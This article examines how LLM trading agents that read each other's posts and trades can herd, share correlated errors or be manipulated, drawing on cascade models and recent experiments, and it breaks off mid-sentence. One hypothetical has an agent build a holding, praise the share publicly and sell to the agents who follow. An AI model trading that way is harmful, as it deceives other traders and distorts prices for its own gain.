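# Market manipulation and herding when AI trading agents read each other's output

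## What trading agents do and what they read

A trading agent is a program built on a large language model (LLM) that reads information about a market, decides what to buy or sell, and places the orders with little or no human approval of each trade. Software has traded on exchanges for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules or statistical models to numbers. An LLM also works from text, so a trading agent can use company filings, news stories, social media posts and the remarks of other traders. Some agents now publish ratings, trades and the reasoning behind them where other agents look before trading.

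One agent's output can therefore become another agent's input, and both agents' orders move the price that each reads next. Traders imitated one another, deceived one another and tacitly cooperated long before LLMs existed. Agents may do these things faster, and many of them run on the same few models.

### One cycle of an agent

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop that LLM trading agents often share. The agent takes in market information, stores what happened before, reasons about a decision, executes a trade and adjusts to the outcome.

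Suppose a customer of Robinhood, an American brokerage app, asks an agent to follow a share with the ticker ROAR. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* uses this ticker in its sample instructions, one of which tells the agent to look at "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" and build the case for and against the share. The model has no live view of the market. Software around it, called the harness, assembles a text from the customer's request and everything the agent has done and found so far, and the model chooses the next step from that text. Wu, Li and Huang (2026), in *Vibe-Trading*, an open framework for building such agents, write this as a formula, which in simplified form is:

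next action ~ π( · | H(task, past actions, past results) )

Here H is the harness, π is the model, and ~ means the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs. A separate workspace carries out the action and returns a result or an error, which goes into the text for the next step. The agent might fetch ROAR's latest quotes, then the morning's news, then a page of posts about the company before proposing an order.

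A rumour from another agent's post enters this text in the same form as an audited filing, and the model has to determine how much weight to give each. Wu and colleagues built a check that confirms that a figure the agent reports came from the calculation it cites, but the check can't be used to verify whether a post about ROAR was true.

In this framework, the model can only propose an order. A gate refuses any order that falls outside the user's mandate, which sets the permitted instruments, order size, total exposure, borrowing, daily activity and an expiry date. If the broker's reply gets lost, the system treats the order as unresolved and checks the broker's records before trying again, to avoid buying twice. These are sensible protections for one account, but they don't stop a thousand accounts from buying the same share at once, each within its own mandate.

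After the trade, the agent may publish an explanation. The next cycle starts with a slightly different price and a few more posts.

Trading agents differ in how much their designs put between the model's output and the order. Robinhood (2026) described in an August engineering post how it rewrote its in-house assistant as "a minimal loop with tools" so that each improvement in the underlying model would reach customers directly. The same design would presumably also expose customers to the model's flaws.

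Research on these systems has concentrated on whether they trade well. Of the studies that Xia and colleagues surveyed, 80 tested complete systems whose actions fed into a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs, and 50 used a time-consistent split between the data for building the system and the data for testing it. Backtests also can't show how an agent affects other agents, because they replay recorded prices that the agent's orders cannot move, and nobody responds to its posts.

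### How an order moves a price

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) at stated prices. Suppose sellers offer 200 shares of ROAR at $50.02, 300 at $50.05 and 500 at $50.10. An agent that needs 600 shares immediately must buy all 200 at $50.02, all 300 at $50.05 and 100 at $50.10, paying about $50.05 a share on average. The order raises the lowest ask from $50.02 to $50.10, and this change is its price impact. In a thin market, where few shares are offered at each price, the same order would raise the lowest ask much more.

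Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker earns the spread, here the four cents between $49.98 and $50.02, as long as buyers and sellers arrive in rough balance. *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood*, in The Information, explains why this matters to a retail broker. Robinhood charges no commission on shares. Instead, trading firms pay it for customers' orders, and those firms profit most reliably when the orders are unlikely to signal a broader move. Orders from agents that react to news faster than people do could be less profitable to fill, while orders from agents with predictable strategies could be more profitable. If many agents buy on the same story, a market maker that sells to them loses money as the price climbs, and it can protect itself by widening the spread or withdrawing its offers.

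A share's price can differ from its fundamental value, which is the value today of its expected future payments. If a share of ROAR will pay $2 a year indefinitely and investors require a 4% return, its fundamental value is $2 / 0.04 = $50. Orders can push the price away from $50 even if those payments don't change.

Simulations often replace the order book with a simpler rule:

P(t) = P(t−1) + δ × net orders / N

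P(t) is the price after period t, net orders are shares bought minus shares sold, and N is the number of traders. The price-impact constant δ (delta) is the amount the price would rise if every trader bought one share. For example, suppose a market has 100 traders, a starting price of $50, a fundamental value that stays at $50, and δ = $2. In one period, 60 traders buy a share each, 20 sell one and 20 do nothing. A market maker supplies the 40 net orders, and the new price is 50 + 2 × 40/100 = $50.80. If the 20 idle traders had read an enthusiastic post and bought a share each as well, net orders would have been 60 and the new price $51.20. In a thinner market with δ = $10, the two prices would be $54 and $56.

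Among other simplifications, the rule holds δ fixed, whereas in a real market the impact of an order grows when market makers pull back, which is when it does the most harm. The rule still shows why the number of traders who act on the same message matters more than the size of any one trader.

### Four channels from one agent to another

Every trading agent has to read the price, and other agents' trades move it. When one agent buys ROAR, the price rises a little, which gives an agent that follows momentum (buying after rises, selling after falls) a reason to buy too. The price doesn't show why an agent or person bought, so a purchase by an agent that misread a headline looks the same as one by someone who knows the company well.

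Public posts and signals carry reasons, true or false. *AI-Trader*, a platform from the HKUDS research group at the University of Hong Kong, exists largely to circulate them. Its earlier version, *AI-Traderv2*, advertised the idea under the heading "Discuss, Then Trade". The platform invites any agent to join after reading a single instruction file. According to its guide for agents, they can post a strategy, open a discussion, or report an "operation", meaning a purchase or sale with its price, quantity and time. Each post earns ten points, and each follower who adopts a signal earns the publisher one more. The README also mentions points for successful predictions, but the guide lists rewards only for publishing and being followed. An agent trying to maximise points under the guide's list would post often and write persuasively, whether or not it was right.

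In copy trading, the receiving agent does not read or judge a trade before making it. On AI-Trader, an operation goes to the publisher's followers for immediate execution. In the market of 100 traders above, with δ = $2, buying one share raises the price by two cents. If 20 followers copy the purchase, the price rises by 42 cents in total, and 20 of the 21 buyers have contributed no information of their own. *What Is AI-Trader?*, a blog post about the platform, lists this contagion as one of the project's risks, with losses concentrating when many accounts follow one wrong signal.

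The least direct way for one agent's output to reach another is through news written from prices or posts. Another of Robinhood's sample questions for an agent is "Why is ROAR up today?", and a person or program has to supply the answer. The Information notes that Robinhood already includes AI-generated market summaries in its paid subscription. A summary may attribute a rise to optimism about the company when the optimism consisted of one agent's post and the purchases that followed it. An agent that reads both the post and the summary then appears to have two independent sources, although both originate in the same post.

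In a live market these channels operate together, so it is hard to tell which one influenced a given agent, but experiments can separate them. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes a prediction market run entirely by software, where LLM traders buy contracts that pay out according to how a question resolves. Each trader sees the past trades, any comments, and the calculated price impact of trades it might make. The experimenters decide for each market whether to allow comments, so they can compare traders who learn from trades alone with traders who can also read each other's comments.

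### How far deployment has gone

Robinhood has the largest retail deployment on record. On May 27, 2026, it began letting customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI programs to outside services (Robinhood, 2026). The agent trades from a separate account and can spend only the money in it, though it can read the customer's other Robinhood accounts. At launch, it could trade only shares. The agent can trade without asking for confirmation if the customer allows it.

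Customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, The Information reported, out of 27.7 million customers. Many were experimenting. Some had agents compete with each other or with their own stock-picking, and some appeared to use the accounts mainly for research. By late September there were more than 150,000 accounts, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). That week Robinhood began offering agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers, with no technical set-up. In a demonstration, customers could choose among two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Luna was to be free until the end of the year, which gives many first-time users a reason to pick the same model.

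How autonomous these in-app agents are depends on a setting. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says that the customer reviews each trade before the agent places it unless the customer switches approvals off. It also lists scheduled, continuous trading as "coming soon". With approvals on, the product is closer to an adviser that can place orders than to a fully autonomous trading agent, although the difference is small if the customer approves every trade without reading it.

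The agents' reported activity is large, but they hold a small share of the platform's assets. Roberts reported that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each of 150,000 accounts. That seems high for customers who mostly experiment, and the count may well include requests for data as well as orders. On the company's third-quarter earnings call in October, which appears in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said that agentic accounts held more than $250 million. That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform and, on September's count of accounts, some $1,700 each.

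Sums like these could move the share price of a small company, where δ is high, but will not move that of a large one. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". If thousands of customers gave that instruction to the same model on the same morning, a few thinly traded shares could receive most of the orders.

AI-Trader has more interaction between agents but much less real money at stake. It began as a benchmark, described in *AI-Trader* (2025), for agents that gathered information and traded without human intervention, and by March 2026 it had become a marketplace for signals. Trading on the platform itself is mostly, and perhaps entirely, paper trading, meaning trades with pretend money at real prices. According to AI-Trader's instruction file for agents, the cash balance is simulated and defaults to $100,000, and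 trades on the prediction market Polymarket use simulated fills. Users can also sync real trades from accounts at Binance, Coinbase or Interactive Brokers to the platform, where others may copy them. The platform is good evidence that agents can publish, discuss and copy at scale, but it is weak evidence about effects on actual prices because neither the README nor the agent guide gives a count of synced real trades.

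Other developers separate simulated and real trading more strictly. The research toolkit described in FinAgent Orchestration's manual, *Live Trading with Robinhood*, keeps backtests, paper trading and real orders separate. By default, a live run performs every step except sending the orders.

Professional finance is moving more slowly. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in thinking so, but a survey supports their view. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026), published a week later, reported that nearly half of the firms surveyed had generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy. Expectations are highest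 in cryptocurrency. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, who heads the analytics company Nansen, said that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. For now, then, autonomous LLM trading with real money is mainly a retail activity with many users and small balances.

### Herding, manipulation and tacit collusion

Roberts suggested that agents might "confer with one another" and move into or out of an asset together. At least three things could cause such a movement.

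Herding means following other traders' choices instead of acting on one's own information. Manipulation means deliberately distorting a price, or other traders' beliefs about it, to profit from how they respond. Legal definitions of manipulation are narrower and vary between countries. Tacit collusion means that rivals, without any agreement, keep prices or trading away from the competitive level because each expects the others to react if it competes harder.

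Suppose ROAR rises 8% in a morning while forty agents buy it. If they bought because they saw others buying, they herded, and possibly nobody planned the rise or gained from it. If the first buyer had built up a holding the day before, praised the share in public and is now selling to the other thirty-nine, it manipulated the market by using their herding. The forty agents might also have had no contact, and made the same mistake because they run on the same model and read the same filing. Tacit collusion might keep the spread on ROAR at ten cents when competition would bring it down to four, but would probably not produce a sudden rise. The spread stays wide because each market-making agent has learned that narrowing its quote only leads the others to match it.

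## How copying other traders' views becomes herding

An agent that buys ROAR because others have bought it may be reasoning correctly, since the earlier buyers might know something it doesn't. Two papers from 1992 showed how people who reason carefully can still all make the same mistake: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both, people choose one after another. Each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. An information cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any one person's private information. From then on, everyone rationally makes the same choice, and later people learn nothing new from those choices.

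### A wrong cascade, step by step

Suppose ROAR is equally likely to be a good or a bad purchase, and its price never changes. Agents take turns deciding whether to buy or sell. Before deciding, each agent receives a private signal that is right two times in three. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent is equally likely to buy or sell.

The odds that the share is good start at 1 to 1. A good signal is twice as likely if the share is good (2/3) as if it is bad (1/3), so it doubles the odds, and a bad signal halves them.

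1. Agent 1 has only its own signal and follows it.
2. Agent 2 can infer agent 1's signal from the trade. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same trade. If not, the two signals cancel and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both bought. Agent 1 must have had a good signal, which doubles the odds. Agent 2's purchase is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a bad signal and a coin toss. It had a probability of 5/6 if the share is good and 2/3 if it is bad, so it multiplies the odds by 5/4, to 2.5 to 1. A bad signal would cut them to 1.25 to 1, which still favours buying, so agent 3 buys whatever its signal.
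4. Agent 4 learns nothing from agent 3's purchase, faces the same odds and buys too. So does everyone after it.

If agents 1 and 2 trade in opposite directions, their signals must have differed, so agent 3 decides as if it were agent 1.

Now suppose the share really is good. The first two agents both buy with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 and both sell with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they trade in opposite directions and the process restarts. The probability that the crowd ends up selling a good share is therefore

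(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

A crowd of a thousand agents does hardly better than one agent acting alone, which would be wrong 33% of the time. The cascade has about a 99% chance of starting by the sixth agent.

Together, the agents have plenty of information but don't use it. If 21 agents published their signals and everyone followed the majority, they would be wrong only 5.6% of the time. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), a theoretical study of agents who learn from their predecessors, shows more generally that when agents can see earlier private signals, the majority's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of signals. Agents who see only actions have to infer the signals behind them.

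A rational cascade is fragile, however, because careful agents know that copied purchases add no evidence. After a hundred purchases, they still put the odds at 2.5 to 1. A single bad public signal cuts the odds to 1.25 to 1, and the next agent with a bad private signal will sell. An agent that mistakes the hundred purchases for a hundred separate pieces of evidence will keep buying even after much worse news.

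### Why a moving price gets in the way

On an exchange, purchases raise the price. Suppose the asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, and a market maker always sets the price at its expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50. After one purchase the odds are 2 to 1 and the price is 66.7. An agent with a bad signal now values the asset at 50, so instead of tossing a coin it sells, and its trade reveals its signal. The same holds later on. If past trades put the probability of a value of 100 at q, the price is 100q, and

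value with a good signal > 100q > value with a bad signal.

An agent with a good signal always buys, an agent with a bad signal always sells, and no cascade starts.

Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998) that herding returns when traders are uncertain whether there is any news at all. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee use a version of Avery and Zemsky's model in which the mechanism is easy to compute. News arrives with a probability of 15%. When it does, 95% of traders receive a signal that is right 70% of the time, and the rest are noise traders, whose orders carry no information. When there is no news, everyone is a noise trader.

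A trader with a signal knows that news has arrived and can infer that earlier trades probably reflect it. The market maker doesn't know whether news has arrived, so it gives each trade only about a 14% chance (0.15 × 0.95) of being informed. After two purchases, it has raised the price from 50 to just 57.9. A trader who has received a bad signal but takes the two purchases into account values the asset at 68.6, and so buys anyway. This herding is temporary. Traders who buy regardless of their signals add no information, but the market maker keeps raising the price. After three more purchases it reaches 69.0, so the next trader with a bad signal sells.

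Herding is therefore most likely when traders can judge better than the market maker whether recent orders reflect news. This may be the case for a small company that a few agents have just started to discuss.

### When agents read reasons as well as trades

Unlike a trade, a post can convey the evidence behind a decision. If agent 2 had written "my signal was bad, but I tossed a coin", agent 3 would not have joined the cascade. Commentary could in principle bring a crowd's error rate close to the 5.6% of pooled signals, if each post reports what its author found independently.

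Posts that repeat one another have the opposite effect. Suppose one agent writes that ROAR has lost its largest customer, a report as reliable as the signals above, and five others restate it in their own words. A reader with a good signal of its own should count the report once, which leaves the odds that ROAR is a good purchase at 2 × 1/2, or 1 to 1. If it double counts by treating the six posts as independent, it gets odds of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 to 32, and puts the chance at 3% instead of 50%.

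To avoid herding, an agent that reads other traders' views has to know where each claim came from. A link or a verbatim quotation would help. A paraphrase hides the fact that several claims share a source, and language models paraphrase very easily. Automatically copied trades hide their origin in the same way.

### The Federal Reserve experiments

Hansen and Lee tested whether language models herd in the market described above. They took the task from a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 professionals from financial institutions in London traded in four groups of eight. Each round, every participant stated in advance what they would do if the signal was white, which suggested a value of 100, and if it was blue, which suggested 0. A computer then picked one participant, drew a signal and carried out the matching choice. Everyone saw the trade and the new price.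 After eight rounds, each participant had traded once.

Participants say what they would do for each signal, so the experimenters can see whether the signal changes their decision. Someone who would buy whether the signal is white or blue is ignoring it. This counts as herding if most earlier trades were also purchases, and as contrarian trading if most were sales.

Four models took the professionals' place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each received the trades so far, its own earlier choices and reasons, and instructions modelled on those given to the professionals. The table shows the percentage of each kind of decision, averaged over the four models. Hansen and Lee estimated the professionals' split between herding and contrarian trading.

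| Choice | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain | Models told when to herd, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 | 18.7 |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 | 21.9 |
| Herded | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 47.4 |
| Contrarian | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Same trade on both signals, no majority to follow | 5.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
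| No trade on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without guidance, the models never herded. Hansen and Lee call following both signals "rational", but that label is too strong when news is uncertain, because herding would have earned more in 37% of the models' decisions.

The models' stated reasons suggest why. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price stood at 61.77. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, based only on the signal's 70% accuracy. Had it also used the trades, it would have valued the asset at 96 on white and 83 on blue, so it would have bought on either signal. About 63% of the models' explanations used the signal alone. For Llama 3 the share was under 5%, but it didn't herd either.

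The same omission explains the contrarian trades. When the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales, a model with a blue signal bought because 30 is more than 15.52. It treated the low price as a bargain and missed the information that the other traders' sales had conveyed.

Hansen and Lee also held the price at 50 throughout, as in the 1992 cascade models. The AI models followed both signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would again have been profitable in over a third of them. The moving price therefore can't explain why the AI models didn't herd.

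Whenever theory favoured herding, the experimenters added a line to the prompt recommending it, such as "it is optimal to follow the herd and buy regardless of the signal". When news was uncertain, herding rose from nothing to 47% of decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40% and Nova Pro in none. Expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experimental currency per decision. Most of the models will therefore herd when told to, but the experiment doesn't show that they would discover the strategy themselves. The profits may be overstated because the formula for the asset's value treats every earlier purchase as if it reflected a signal, which is no longer true once agents herd.

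Hansen and Lee then simulated 100 periods of trading from these choices. The typical price approached the asset's value faster with guided agents than with unguided ones, but the average error never vanished. The final error was at most 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 100 in three quarters of the runs, but it was 99.99 in the worst, because wrong signals had started a cascade. Rational herding can also be socially useful. In an earlier version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) give the example of depositors who withdraw from a bank that really is insolvent.

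Changing the models' temperature, personas or pay made little difference, and the agents still didn't herd over 20 rounds. When news was uncertain, the models followed both signals 98.5% of the time with green for good news and red for bad, but only 50.8% of the time with the colours reversed. After the reversal, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, and Claude 3.7, the most capable of the four, behaved much as before. All four models are several generations older than those Robinhood now offers its customers, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents.

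### Copying analysts and copying the crowd

Models behave quite differently when the text they read includes someone's opinion. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 19 models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Each report was about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and stated the analyst's own rating in its first sentence. The models also read versions without that sentence and versions in which it gave a false rating.

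GPT-5 agreed with the analyst in 87.4% of cases without the rating and 94.6% with it. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, agreement rose from 84.4% to 98.3%. When the rating was false, models agreed with it between 11% and 60% of the time, depending on the model. The models' individual scores average about 38%, although the paper's text gives roughly 30%.

A model can match a false rating without copying it, because it may have disagreed with the analyst anyway. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in 12.6% of cases when it saw no rating, but matched the false rating in 33.5% of cases when it saw one. The false rating must therefore account for at least 20.9 percentage points of the 33.5%. The same calculation for gemma-7b, the least susceptible model, is consistent with no influence.

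Copying analysts also means copying their optimism. Analysts were bullish in 72% of these reports and bearish in 0.3%. Hu and Zhao classed 30% of the cases as bullish and 30% as bearish, based on later returns. The analysts' ratings were right about 33% of the time. A model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 40%, so neither the analysts nor the models that copied them showed much skill.

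*Fin-Bias* involves one model and one human opinion, so no copied view reaches another agent. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents can see what earlier agents recommended. They adapted the Music Lab, an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Their agents looked at 48 newly generated song titles, chose four, read the lyrics and recommended any number of the four. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents chose independently. In 16 further populations of 720, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and in half of these populations the most popular titles were also listed first.

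The experimenters used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the shares of recommendations, p, moved from the independent shares, p₀. The divergence is the sum over all songs of p × log(p/p₀), and it is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Averaged across models, it was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was also ordered by popularity. For every model, with the ordered list, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later share better than its independent appeal did.

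Human crowds partly recovered, with later downloads matching the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 groups. Among the models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and with the ordered list the average change was about zero. This persistence would be expected if the agents treated every recommendation as fresh evidence, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

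More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with the ordered list, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, diverged more than eight times as far. The comparison with people is rough because people heard the songs, while the models read only the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the models also had no incentive to be accurate and that each population ran on a single model.

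### Why the results differ

On their own, the Federal Reserve experiments suggest that agents will herd less than people, while the song experiment suggests that they will herd much more. But the tasks differ in several important ways.

Hansen and Lee's models had a signal with a stated accuracy of 70%, so they could easily calculate an answer without considering the other traders. To use the trading history, they would have had to infer what each trade revealed about a hidden signal. Analysts' ratings and counts of recommendations require no such inference. A model that reads a long report or a set of lyrics also has no number for the strength of its own evidence, so it has less to weigh against someone else's view. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because asking an agent side by side what it would do with a white signal and with a blue signal encourages two different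 answers.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) supports part of this explanation. Each of nine models received one private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers, who were each as reliable as the signal. The experimenters used the models' choices and stated confidence to estimate how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight that probability theory prescribes. In an investment task with signals that were right 70% of the time, the models gave their own signal a weight of 0.85 and each adviser about 0.71. In a legal task with signals that were right only 55% of the time, they gave their own signal 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55. Whether the prompt described the adviser as a human or an AI made no difference.

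In a medical task with signals that were right two times in three, as in the worked example, models facing evenly balanced evidence followed their own signal 54% of the time, close to a coin toss. The legal task differed in subject as well as signal accuracy, so the legal setting may account for some of the extra deference. The pattern does fit the Federal Reserve result, though, since that task also concerned an investment and a 70% signal. Most evidence about tomorrow's share price is probably closer to 55% accurate than to 70%.

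Popularity also influenced which songs the agents read about. When they could assess 12 titles instead of four, their choices diverged less from independent choice. A trading agent that screens thousands of shares has the same problem. If it starts from a list of the most discussed tickers, the crowd has chosen its candidates before it weighs any evidence. Unlike songs, though, shares can become more expensive as they become popular. A rising price gives an agent that compares price with value a reason to stop buying, but gives a momentum trader a reason to continue.

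So a single "herding rate" for a model would mean little. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated social networks, in which agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Measurements of one agent predicted how far a post would spread, including the fraction of initial posters needed to set off a large cascade, but only if they covered the agent's responses to different numbers of contacts sharing the post. Responses also varied with the post's content. For trading agents, the equivalent test would vary the number of other agents recommending a stock and the reasons they gave.

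Live agents work with long texts, opinions in plain language and evidence of unknown strength. These conditions are closer to those in *Fin-Bias* and the song experiment than to those in the Federal Reserve's laboratory, and they make copying more likely than the zero in Hansen and Lee's table suggests. Better models and moving prices should reduce copying, but nobody has established by how much.

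### Copying on live platforms

No one appears to have published a measurement of herding among live trading agents. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found none in the studies they reviewed for their November survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, and described the question of which behaviour dominates in live markets as untested.

A standard measure is available. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny devised it for fund managers in the 1990s:

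herding in a share = | proportion of its traders who bought − average proportion across all shares | − the gap expected by chance

If 32 of the 40 agents that traded ROAR in a day bought it, the proportion buying is 0.80. If the proportion across all stocks is 0.50, the gap is 0.30. Chance would produce a gap of about 0.06 among 40 independent traders, which leaves 0.24. That would be strong evidence that the agents traded in the same direction, but not that they copied each other, because agents that run on the same model can agree without communicating.

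To isolate the effect of copying, a platform could delay other agents' posts for a random half of its agents and compare what the two halves bought. Ordinary records would also help, and AI-Trader presumably counts adopted signals, since it awards points for them. Robinhood can see the orders of an agent that a customer connects from outside, but probably not the posts the agent read before trading.

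## Why agents that read the same text make the same mistakes

Agents can trade in the same direction without seeing each other's trades or posts. Suppose ROAR reports a jump in profit that comes from the sale of a building, and forty agents mistake it for growth in the business. All forty buy, and they would have bought even if they couldn't see any other agent's posts or trades. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to fall in the same direction at the same time, so they don't cancel out.

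Agents can make the same mistake because they share training data, a model, a prompt or a source. Developers train large models on much the same public text, so models from different companies can learn the same false claims. Agents that run on the same model share all its tendencies, and Robinhood's in-app agents use models from only two suppliers. A popular prompt or harness can direct thousands of agents to the same few indicators. Agents that search for news about a small company will probably find the same three articles, and if one of these is wrong, using a different model for each agent may not prevent the shared mistake.

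Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop variety, which one disease can wipe out. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that a group of decision-makers can end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before.

### What averaging cannot remove

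Suppose N agents each estimate ROAR's fundamental value. Their errors average zero over many shares and have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ (rho). Under the simple pricing rule introduced earlier, the price moves by δ times the average order, so any error that survives averaging ends up in the price. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances, each σ², and N(N−1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

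Var(average error) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the term (1−ρ)σ²/N but not ρσ², so the variance of the average can't fall below ρσ². If each estimate typically misses by $5, then σ² = 25, and the average of 100 independent estimates typically misses by $0.50. With ρ = 0.5, the average of 100 estimates typically misses by $3.55, and a million agents would only reduce this to $3.54.

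The same result gives the effective number of independent agents, meaning how many independent agents would produce an equally accurate average:

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

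A crowd can therefore become less accurate even when its individual members are more accurate. Suppose people's estimates typically miss by $10 with a correlation of 0.1, while agents' estimates miss by $5 with a correlation of 0.5. As a crowd grows, the mean squared error of its average estimate falls toward a floor of 0.1 × 100 = 10 for people and 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 for agents. A large crowd of agents is thus slightly less accurate than a large crowd of people, even though each agent is twice as accurate as each person.

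The formula leaves out any constant bias. If every agent overvalues every share by $3, adding more agents won't remove that $3 error from the average, even if the rest of their errors are independent.

### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. On the Helm leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions), pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On HuggingFace's leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

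When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on 60% of the questions they both missed, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed on 74%. Models from different companies don't always make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

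*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the effective-number formula to nine models that took language inference tests. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. On two of the three datasets, the best single model beat the nine models' combined vote.

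Copies of one model can make even more similar mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten independent agents with an error rate of 44% would all be right or all be wrong on only about one question in 300. These agents were unanimous far more often, though some of the agreement may have come from following the market price, which they could see.

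Forecasting real events is closer to what traders do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

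These measurements probably overstate how much the models share flaws, because some questions are hard for everyone. If three careful forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, although none reasoned badly. Similarly, one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may tempt any reader more than the other wrong answers do.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate models' agreement from the effect of question difficulty. Across 27,842 questions, the models' median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.498. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question, the median correlation was −0.018. A later test of ten models still found a small positive link between models of different families. The adjustment may also remove some shared mistakes. If Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own answers,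 as is usual with this method, a misconception common to all the models would make a question look hard, and the adjustment would then attribute their shared errors to difficulty.

The price of ROAR will be wrong whether the forty agents share a flaw or the filing would have confused anyone, but the remedy depends on which it is. Using more varied models can dilute a flaw that only some of them have. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found this when it combined forecasts from Grok 4 with those of models that made different errors. Variety does little when a filing misleads every model, and human traders might have misread it too.

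### More capable models, more similar trades

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured correlation in trading decisions themselves. They split each order into two parts:

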